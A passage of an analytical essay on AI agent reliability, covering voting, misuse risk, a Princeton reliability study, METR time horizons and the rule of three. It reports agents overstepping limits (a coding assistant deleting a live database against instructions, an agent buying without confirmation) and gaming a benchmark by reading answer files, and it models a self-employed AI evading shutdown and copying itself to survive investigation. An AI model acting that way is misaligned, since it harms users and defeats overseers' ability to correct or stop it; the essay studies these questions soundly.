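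Shared errors appeared even in the Towers of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues discarded any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, because both were signs that the model had become confused. Under looser rules, the first two answers would both have been wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Even under the strict rules, one move took 18 rounds to settle. Shared errors are probably a bigger problem on most real tasks. Copies of a model have the same training, rival models learn from much of the same text, and agents that see one another's work can copy its faults.

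Engineers can make shared errors less likely by using checkers that differ from one another. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, is software, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean's developers recommend running important proofs through several checkers, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. A public collection now has 36 checkers. Independent checks are harder to find for judgments such as whether an agent should approve a loan.

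Redundancy doesn't defeat the case for a reliability condition, but the condition should measure the failure rate and cost of the whole system, including its votes and checks, because those are what an employer cares about. If voting among ten inexpensive answers reduces failures a hundredfold, enough to meet the condition, a forecaster who measures only single answers will predict that transformative AI will arrive later than it does.

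### Danger before reliability

People may also want a threshold to warn them of danger, and AI can be dangerous long before it is reliable. A criminal who uses AI to break into computers can usually try again after a failure, and may need only one success. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts (pass@300) is about 95%. A system that fails this often would be useless to an employer but still dangerous to the criminal's victims. The criminal also has little reason to care about the damage that failed attempts do to other people.

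Some attacks are harder to repeat because a mistake alerts the target. If an attack has 20 steps and the AI gets through each one undetected 90% of the time, the whole attack works about 12% of the time. A more reliable AI would help the attacker, but so would more targets. An attacker who tries ten separate targets has about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once.

More reliability wouldn't remove this danger, and could make it worse by giving criminals a better tool. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user wants.

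In the LessWrong discussion of the software engineer that fails 1% of the time, the commenter who asked when AI "can employ itself" pointed out that such an AI wouldn't have to meet an employer's standards. It might earn money online and rent its own computers, for example. The break-even formula would still apply, but L would include only the losses the AI bore itself. If a failure cost $10,000 and only $100 of that fell on the AI, the success rate it needed would drop from 99.06% to 52.5%.

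However, an AI would need to be quite reliable to keep going without human help. Suppose that each day it has a 1% chance of making a mistake that ends its independence, such as losing all its money or alerting someone who can shut it down. Its chance of lasting a year is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6%. To raise that to 90%, it would have to cut the daily risk to about one in 3,500. It could reduce the risk by checking its plans more carefully, but people might notice the extra computing.

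Copying could make up for some of this unreliability. With a 1% daily risk, each copy lasts 100 days on average, so if each one makes a new copy every 50 days, their number grows. People might also dismiss some of their mistakes as ordinary software bugs. But if one copy's mistake led investigators to all the others, copying would offer little protection. Like voting, it depends on failures being largely independent.

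The argument from misuse shows that reliability is the wrong test for deciding when to introduce safety measures, because a government that waited until AI was reliable enough to employ could act too late to prevent an attack. The argument has little bearing on when companies will hand over important work, since they bear the consequences of failures as well as successes. The possibility of self-employed AI is a weaker objection. Such an AI would not have to meet an employer's standard, but it would still have to meet a demanding one to survive for years by its own efforts.

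### Does capability bring reliability with it?

Someone could argue that a threshold needn't mention reliability, even if reliability matters, because any sufficiently capable system will be reliable. A model that gets everything right is automatically consistent, and it can truthfully express complete confidence in every answer. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and compare it with fairness, since a classifier that never makes an error can't make more errors about one group than another.

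But Rabanser and colleagues call the argument "practically vacuous", because it holds only at perfect accuracy, and current agents are far from that. Below perfect accuracy, two models with the same accuracy can be very different to work with, because an owner can plan around failures that always fall on the same tasks, but not around unpredictable ones. A model can also score well on a benchmark and then fail when a user rephrases the instructions. They expect accuracy to stay well short of perfect for the foreseeable future, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. In their own tests, two years of rapid gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability.

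The point about harder benchmarks is less convincing for ordinary jobs. Researchers replace a test when models master it, but a company's payroll doesn't become harder every year. A model that often fails at cutting-edge research could be close to perfect at work that earlier models often got wrong. A more capable agent might also get better at detecting its own uncertainty, and take more care when a mistake would be serious, as competent people do. Greater capability could therefore make a model reliable enough for a fixed job, even if no model ever became perfect at everything.

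The accuracy a system needs still depends on how much harm its failures would cause, as the break-even formula showed. Higher accuracy makes both minor and disastrous failures rarer, but the difference between them matters unless accuracy is perfect.

The claim that capability brings reliability is therefore not a good reason to drop the reliability condition. If the claim is true, agents will meet the condition soon after they become able to do the work, so adding it will hardly change the forecast. But if reliability lags years behind ability, a forecast without the condition will be too early for any work that nobody can check easily.

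## How reliable are AI agents now?

The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on whether reliability lags behind ability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, by repeating tasks and changing the conditions. Their headline finding is that reliability improved only slightly, but their detailed results show more progress, because some of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how they score reliability.

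### How the study tested agents

The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and reason through several steps. People typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change, cancel or refund bookings. The agent passes a task only if the airline's database is exactly correct at the end.

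Both benchmarks had faults that could distort the results. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the key, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy is 52.8% on the original set and 71.8% on the cleaned one, according to Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google. On GAIA, agents could cheat because they had access to a file that contained the answers, and in many cases they went straight to a website with a copy of the benchmark, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard. The researchers blocked both routes before they produced the final results.

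They measured four aspects of reliability taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness is whether its accuracy holds up when conditions change. To test robustness, they had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite the instructions in the careless style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. They also renamed data fields, changed date formats and made some of the agent's tools fail. The robustness score is the accuracy under these conditions divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1.

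Predictability is how well an agent's confidence indicates whether it is right. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They define safety narrowly, as how rarely the agent breaks rules and how little harm it does when it breaks them. GPT-4o checked the record of each τ-bench conversation for violations such as a wrong refund or a failure to check the customer's identity.

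### Two agents that both score 60%

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times, and each succeeds in 30 of its 50 attempts. The steady agent solves the same six tasks every time and never solves the other four, while the erratic agent solves every task three times out of five.

The study's formula for outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of attempts at task t that succeed. A task scores 1 if the attempts all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed. The steady agent therefore scores 1, while the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

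To measure calibration, the researchers sort the attempts into ten bands by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the success rate:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) |s_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of attempts in band b, N is the total number of attempts, s_b is the band's success rate and c_b is its average confidence. Suppose the steady agent states 95% confidence on the tasks it solves and 5% on the others. Its confidence is off by five percentage points in both bands, so it scores 0.95. If the erratic agent always states 90% confidence, it is off by 30 points and scores 0.70.

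The erratic agent could become perfectly calibrated by always stating 60% confidence, but its owner still wouldn't know which results to check. The study therefore also measures discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Princeton University's *Methodology* counts a tie as half, so an agent that is equally confident about everything scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The overall predictability score, which combines calibration and discrimination, is 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure).

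The formula for safety is

safety = 1 − (share of attempts with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If the steady agent breaks a minor rule in 8 of its 50 attempts and the erratic agent does something seriously harmful in 2 of 50, both score 0.96.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 60% |
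| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Calibration | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Discrimination | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Predictability | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Safety | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging it with the other scores would hide rare disasters. But the safety score has a similar problem, because the worst violation counts only four times as much as a minor one, even though deleting a company's database can do thousands of times as much damage as a small mistake in a refund.

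### Accuracy and reliability over two years

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Two pairs of models show how it has changed. Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash in April 2025 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give the scores for the OpenAI models.

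| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GAIA | Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.7% | 79.2% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
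| Safety | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Accuracy rose by 33 percentage points for the Gemini models and 19 for the GPT models, while overall reliability rose by only 0.10 and 0.08. However, reliability had less room to rise, since even very weak agents score well on it. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, solved only 20.5% of the τ-bench tasks but had a reliability score of 0.70. It is fairer to compare how much of the remaining shortfall each new model removed. The newer Gemini model had 61% fewer failures than the older one, and the newer GPT model had 48% fewer. In both pairs, the gap between the reliability score and 1 shrank by about 40%. For these models, reliability improved only a little more slowly than accuracy did on τ-bench, but clearly more slowly on GAIA.

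Rabanser and colleagues found a similar difference across all 15 models, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's limited set of actions makes consistent behaviour easier. Gemini Flash improved on GAIA, but Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable there than their predecessors.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier draft of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that although reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, its progress isn't necessarily slow. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years, but the researchers expect progress to slow in the way Karpathy described. Even a perfect score wouldn't mean agents had stopped failing, because an agent that failed every task in exactly the same way, and always said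 it had failed, could score highly. GPT-5.5's score of 0.89 therefore doesn't mean it has almost one nine of reliability.

### Consistency

GPT-5.5's consistency score on τ-bench was only slightly higher than GPT-5.2's, but GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at many more tasks. The published scores give a rough estimate of how many. The study describes five attempts at each task, but the scores on the cleaned τ-bench fit three. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 attempts (three at each of the 26 tasks), and no number of successes in 130 attempts (five at each) would give that figure. With three attempts per task, the accuracy and consistency scores imply the following results. The figures for the oldest model come from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

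| | Solved every time | Solved sometimes | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 1 to 3 | 7 | 16 to 18 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 |

The number of tasks with mixed results fell only from seven to five, so the consistency score barely changed. Most of the gain came from tasks that went from never solved to always solved. An owner would value that improvement highly, but it doesn't raise the consistency score, because the formula treats a task that always fails as perfectly consistent. GPT-5.5's pass^3 was about 70% and its pass@3 about 90%, using the statistics from the first section.

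The dashboard's averages imply that GPT-5.5's outcome consistency was much lower on GAIA (0.60) than on τ-bench (0.83). On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the 15 agents' outcome consistency ranges from 0.58 to 0.84. Claude 3 Haiku is among the most consistent, at 0.84, because it consistently failed most tasks, solving only 12.9% of them.

These scores use a more lenient formula than the ones the researchers first published. A statistical mistake in the original formula gave a task zero unless every attempt had the same result, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored zero, as did one that succeeded three times. Under the corrected formula, those results score 0.36 and 0.04.

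Agents also varied in how they reached the same result. They tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order, and their costs could change a lot between attempts, especially on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. That variety could help an agent recover when its usual approach fails, but it makes the agent's work harder to audit.

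### Confidence, changed conditions and rule-breaking

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Part of this improvement may come from accuracy. An agent that always stated 100% confidence would get a calibration score equal to its accuracy, so its score would rise as it solved more tasks, even though its confidence would still not distinguish its successes from its failures. Gemini 3.5 Flash looks close to this case on τ-bench, with an accuracy of 80.8%, a calibration score of 0.81 and a discrimination score of 0.52, barely better than guessing.

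The improvement is more convincing for Anthropic's models. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues singled out Claude Opus 4.5 as well calibrated and found that Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. The best-calibrated agent on GAIA scored 0.97 for calibration with an accuracy of 68.5%. It couldn't have scored that high by always claiming to be certain.

Discrimination matters more to an owner who wants to check only the doubtful results, but it has not improved consistently. It rose from 0.57 to 0.72 between the two GPT models on τ-bench, but fell from 0.77 to 0.57 between the two Gemini models on GAIA. Using Gemini 3.5 Flash's confidence to choose which GAIA answers to check would be little better than choosing at random.

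Most agents handled tool failures well, but the test was mild. The testing software disrupted 20% of tool calls, then retried each disrupted call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Agents therefore had to deal with failures in only about 2% of calls. Rephrased instructions caused more trouble, cutting accuracy on the GAIA benchmark by 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. This weakness is worrying because customers will often phrase requests differently from the ones a developer tested.

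Rule-following improved most clearly. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 50 of its 78 attempts on τ-bench, and GPT-5.5 did so in 5 of 78. That is a tenfold reduction, or one more "nine" of reliability, in about two years. The average severity of the violations fell much less, from 0.70 to 0.60, and wrong charges and refunds remained the most common type of violation. The earlier GPT-5.2 broke a rule in 4 of its 78 attempts, but a difference of one attempt is too small to show that GPT-5.5 is worse.

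### Disasters the tests could miss

Agents have already caused the kind of harm that a safety score should predict. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, bought something without the user's confirmation. Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after travelling, which was against the airline's policy. The airline argued in a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay damages.

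Rabanser and colleagues believe that their tests could have revealed the weaknesses behind the Replit and Operator failures before release. That is plausible for weaknesses that show up often, and the study is good evidence about those. But it provides almost no evidence about rare failures. If an agent deleted a database in one task out of 1,000, a test with 78 attempts would have only about a 7.5% chance of catching it. GAIA has more tasks, but they mostly involve finding information, so an agent has few opportunities to do serious damage.

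The safety results also depend on GPT-4o, which is weaker than the newest agents it judged and may miss a subtle violation or flag a harmless action. On each benchmark, Rabanser and colleagues tested only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. A better scaffold might make the same model more reliable. They also excluded deliberate attacks, such as instructions hidden in a web page to mislead the agent. Including such attacks would probably make agents look worse.

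Developers have released several stronger models since May 2026. Their scores may differ from those of earlier models, particularly on τ-bench, where GPT-5.5 was 19 points more accurate than a model released four months earlier.

### Success on real work

More recent evidence comes from real work, although it measures average success, not consistency. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks from its staff without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates also varied greatly by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

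The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, but the failure rate fell only from 77% to 54%, far short of the tenfold drop that would add one nine of reliability. The figures may understate progress if researchers gave the agents harder tasks as they improved. They also don't distinguish agents that stopped and asked for help from agents that handed over convincing but wrong results, which do much more harm.

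The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) covers a wider range of work. Agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. When the index came out, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

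That is very fast progress for 13 months, but Fable 5.2 still fell short on almost 59% of projects. Not all of those would count as failures in ordinary business, since a second freelancer wouldn't match the first on every project either, and a client might accept slightly worse work at a much lower price. But a client who used every result without checking it would often get worse work than they could have bought from a person.

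Success rates like these can still be good enough for work that people check. Rabanser and colleagues think an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably could be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable if it worked alone. OpenAI's researchers find agents useful at much lower success rates. The median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, even though the agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

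## How far does the forecast date move when the required success rate rises?

Agents succeed more often at short tasks than at long ones, so the length of task people can give them depends on the success rate they require. METR measures this length with the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Horizons count the time a skilled person would need, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent's 80% and 99% horizons are shorter than its 50% horizon, so a forecast that requires a higher success rate gives a later date. How much later depends on how the success rate falls as tasks get longer and on how quickly horizons grow.

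### How METR reads off a time horizon

METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from one second to more than 20 hours. For each task, METR averages the times of professionals' successful attempts, or uses an expert's estimate if it has no usable times. An agent tries each task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

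METR fits a curve to these results. If t is the time a task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β is a slope, then

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At a 50% success rate, the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% the bracket equals 1/4, and at 99% it equals 1/99. When β is small, the curve is shallow and the horizons for different success rates are far apart.

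In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

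In METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's account of the results, which says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At the start of the year, METR described a long-run trend of one doubling every six or seven months.

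### From 50% to 99%

Requiring a higher success rate delays the forecast date by the number of doublings that separate the horizons at the two success rates, multiplied by the time each doubling takes. For example, if an agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, the 80% horizon must double 2.3 times to reach the current 50% horizon. If both horizons double every 4.3 months, agents would reach any given task length at 80% success about 10 months after they reached it at 50%.

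The same curve gives a 99% horizon. A ratio of five means 4^(1/β) = 5, so 1/β is about 1.16. The 99% horizon is then 1/99^1.16, or about 1/207, of the 50% horizon. A 207-fold increase takes 7.7 doublings, or about 33 months.

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simpler curve that also fits METR's data reasonably well. He assumes that an agent faces a constant hazard, meaning the same risk of failure in each minute's worth of work (in human time). This is the rule from earlier that a job of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ, applied to time instead of steps. The success rate halves with every additional h of work:

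success rate = 2^(−t/h)

p-horizon = h × log₂(1/p)

Ord's curve puts the 99% horizon at about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, for a delay of about 26 months.

| Success rate required | Share of 50% horizon, METR's curve | Delay | Share of 50% horizon, constant hazard | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/5 | 10 months | 1/3.1 | 7 months |
| 90% | 1/13 | 16 months | 1/6.6 | 12 months |
| 99% | 1/207 | 33 months | 1/69 | 26 months |
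| 99.9% | about 1/3,000 | 50 months | 1/693 | 41 months |

Beyond 90% reliability, each additional nine (99%, then 99.9%, and so on) delays the forecast date by about 17 months on METR's curve, or 14 months if the hazard rate is constant. This resembles Karpathy's "march of nines", although his team at Tesla took longer to achieve each nine.

The delays are proportional to the doubling time. On METR's curve, requiring 99% success would delay the forecast by 28 months if time horizons double every 3.6 months, and by 54 months if they double every seven. The doubling time is one of the more robust numbers in METR's data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the result never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 4.3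 months per doubling, an error that size would move every forecast date by about five months, but it wouldn't change the delay between one success rate and another.

The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons affects the forecast date more. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. A commenter on *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* listed the ratios for a dozen OpenAI models and found no consistent trend. They ranged from about 3.5 for GPT-3.5 to 6.8 for a version of o1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a ratio of 10.6. On METR's curve, a ratio of 3.5 implies a delay of about 26 months for 99% success, and a ratio of 10.6 implies about 49 months.

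### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

If these formulas worked well at high success rates, they would give believable 99% horizons for particular agents. They don't. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's curve implies a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds, while a constant hazard implies about 10 minutes. METR's curve also gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds, longer than that of Opus 4.6, even though Opus 4.6 can do much longer tasks. (METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method between the two measurements, but the mistake tended to lower 80% horizons, so correcting GPT-5's figures would probably widen the gap.)

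METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but language models occasionally fail them. A few such failures make the whole curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though this hypothetical agent was better than the real one. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours. By the same formula, the 99% horizon would rise from 19 seconds to nearly four minutes.

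Some of the other reasonable curves METR tried cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, and some doubled their 80% horizons. If one curve did both for Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon would fall from ten times its 80% horizon to a little over three times, close to the ratio a constant hazard implies. The curve that best predicted results on unseen tasks gave every model the same slope and puts Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about a fifth of its 50% horizon. This makes the 33-month illustration more plausible than the four-year delay that METR's standard curve implies for this model.

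Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, confirmed that a shared slope predicts better than METR's separate ones, and improved on it by letting difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. In METR's tasks, difficulty for AI hardly increases between two minutes and 30 minutes, so a small gain in capability could move an agent's horizon across that whole range. If the same is true at high success rates, a 99% horizon of two minutes might reach 30 minutes well before the 17 months that a steady 4.3-month doubling implies.

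Even the 80% horizon isn't measured independently. METR explained in a January 2026 note that its curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit high and low success rates separately. As a result, an agent that improves at the hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The 80% figure was originally "kind of an afterthought".

METR thinks the existing tasks can't support an estimate for 99%. It would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, which is more than it now has in total. The tasks would also have to be varied and realistic enough to include the kinds that agents fail in actual use. Errors in the tasks or their marking would have to affect far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of a mistake, a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would have to report the agent's 99% horizon as zero.

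People might not have a 99.9% horizon either. One of METR's alternative curves caps success at 99.5% however short the task. METR took the idea from research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Under such a cap, no task is short enough for 99.9% success. A forecaster who requires 99.9% success on METR's tasks may therefore be setting a standard that the people METR timed could not meet.

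The meaning of a success rate at a given task length is also somewhat ambiguous. METR's curve describes the average over all tasks of that length, and failures cluster on particular tasks. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that across 26 AI systems, repeated attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases. If attempts were independent, METR's shared-slope curve would predict only about 60%.

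These agents are therefore more like the steady agent from the last section than the erratic one. An owner who knows which tasks an agent always completes could hand those tasks to it long before its 99% horizon reached their length. Identifying those tasks is hard, because an agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task would still complete it six times out of six more than half the time.

### Comparing agents with people instead

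People also fail more often at longer tasks, so a fixed success rate becomes a tougher standard as tasks get longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task at which an AI still succeeds more often than the people METR timed. By this measure, horizons have doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. If both trends continued, AI would reach one-month tasks in December 2026 by the proposed measure and in November 2030 by METR's.

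The calculation uses log odds, the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. In log odds, METR's curves become straight lines. If the AI's line is a − b log₂ t and the human line is A − B log₂ t, they cross where

log₂ t = (a − A) / (b − B)

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for people. But people's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer, so they succeeded more often than GPT-5 on tasks of more than about four and a half hours.

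As the two slopes become similar, b − B approaches zero and the crossing point goes to infinity. Claude Opus 4.5's slope was 0.40, against 0.38 for people, so its horizon by this measure came out at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The proposal's author warns against taking this number seriously and points out that both curves predict almost no successes for tasks that long.

The human results were also poor. On the fitted curve, people have a 22% chance of success on a 16-hour task, and METR doubts that its participants had enough incentive to finish the long tasks. If METR improved how it pays them and their success rate at 16 hours rose to 50%, Opus 4.5's horizon would fall by a factor of more than ten billion, from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes, slightly below the 39.4 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

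The projected date when AI overtakes people on tasks of every length is more stable. It moves from September 2026 with the measured human results to December 2026 if people succeed at half of 16-hour tasks, and to April 2027 if they succeed at 80%. But this stability comes partly from fitting the trend with a hyperbola, which always reaches infinity at a finite date. The evidence for choosing a hyperbola also depended heavily on which models the analysis included.

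Human parity doesn't measure reliability against rare failures, because an AI could beat METR's participants on 16-hour tasks and still fail three-quarters of those tasks.

### What timeline forecasts assume

Forecasters who use METR's data have chosen different success rates. METR extrapolated that 50% horizons would reach one month of work (167 hours) in 2030, and still stood by that estimate in January 2026. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast from 2025, instead projected accelerating growth in 80% horizons.

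According to a commenter in tdo's thread, the accelerating line in *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at about four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the best 50% horizon at that point, had an 80% horizon of only about 27 minutes. That was roughly a ninth of what the line predicted, or more than a year behind at 4.3 months per doubling. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so someone who overlooked the success rate would have thought that AI was ahead of the forecast.

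The same trend gives quite different dates for a one-month horizon, depending on the required success rate. If the 50% horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach one month of work, or 167 hours, in mid-2027. The 80% horizon would reach 167 hours in early 2028 if it stays at a fifth of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon would reach it in late 2029 on METR's curve, or in spring 2029 with a constant hazard. These dates assume that month-long tasks resemble METR's shorter ones, but most month-long projects involve working with other people, unlike METR's tasks.

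Uncertainty about future growth can move the dates further than that. The AI Futures Model, another forecast based on time horizons, predicts when AI will reach a milestone called Automated Coder. METR notes that changing one setting, how quickly growth accelerates, can move that date anywhere between 2028 and 2050. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves that matched the existing data equally well. For a horizon of 125 years, one gave a 95% range of June 2031 to October 2033, and another gave July 2028 to March 2032.

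Accelerating growth would also shorten the delay caused by requiring a higher success rate, because later doublings would take less time. If the first doubling took 4.3 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the delay for 99% success on METR's curve would fall from 33 months to about 24. The delay would be longer if growth slowed.

Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually than for software and research tasks, partly because the models had poor perception. If horizons for visual computer use also doubled every 4.3 months, they would trail those for software by 23 to 29 months. Switching the forecast from software to screen-based office work, while still requiring only 50% success, would therefore delay the date about as much as staying with software and raising the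 requirement to 99%.

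## How many failure-free trials would prove that failures are rare?

METR thinks it would need about 300 varied tasks in each band of task lengths to measure a 99% horizon. A simple formula from reliability engineering gives almost the same number. To show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 99% of the time, an agent needs about 300 trials without a failure. It needs about 3,000 to show 99.9% and 300,000 to show 99.999%.

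### The success-run formula

Suppose that a system fails each trial with probability F, and that the trials are independent. Its reliability per trial is R = 1 − F, so its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is Rⁿ. The tester wants a test that an unacceptable system would rarely pass by luck. If R is the lowest acceptable reliability and C is the confidence level, a system at that limit should pass with probability 1 − C. Setting Rⁿ = 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

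n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

When failures are rare, ln(R) is very close to −F. At 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3, so

n ≈ 3/F

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works in reverse. If a system gets through n trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Drug companies use the rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

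For small samples, the exact formula is better. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) describes a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, researchers can say with 90% confidence that the treatment brings the rate below 31%.

A test with a 95% confidence level passes an unacceptable agent at most 5% of the time. The chance that an agent which passes is acceptable can be lower than 95%, because it also depends on how many of the agents tested were unacceptable. Suppose companies submit 100 agents, of which 90 have failure rates just over the limit and ten never fail. On average, 4.5 of the 90 and all ten of the others will pass, so almost a third of the agents that pass will be unacceptable.

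### How far would a car have to drive?

The best-known use of these methods is *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock (2016) for the research organisation RAND. They asked how many miles self-driving cars would have to cover to show that they were as safe as human drivers, whose rate on US roads in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

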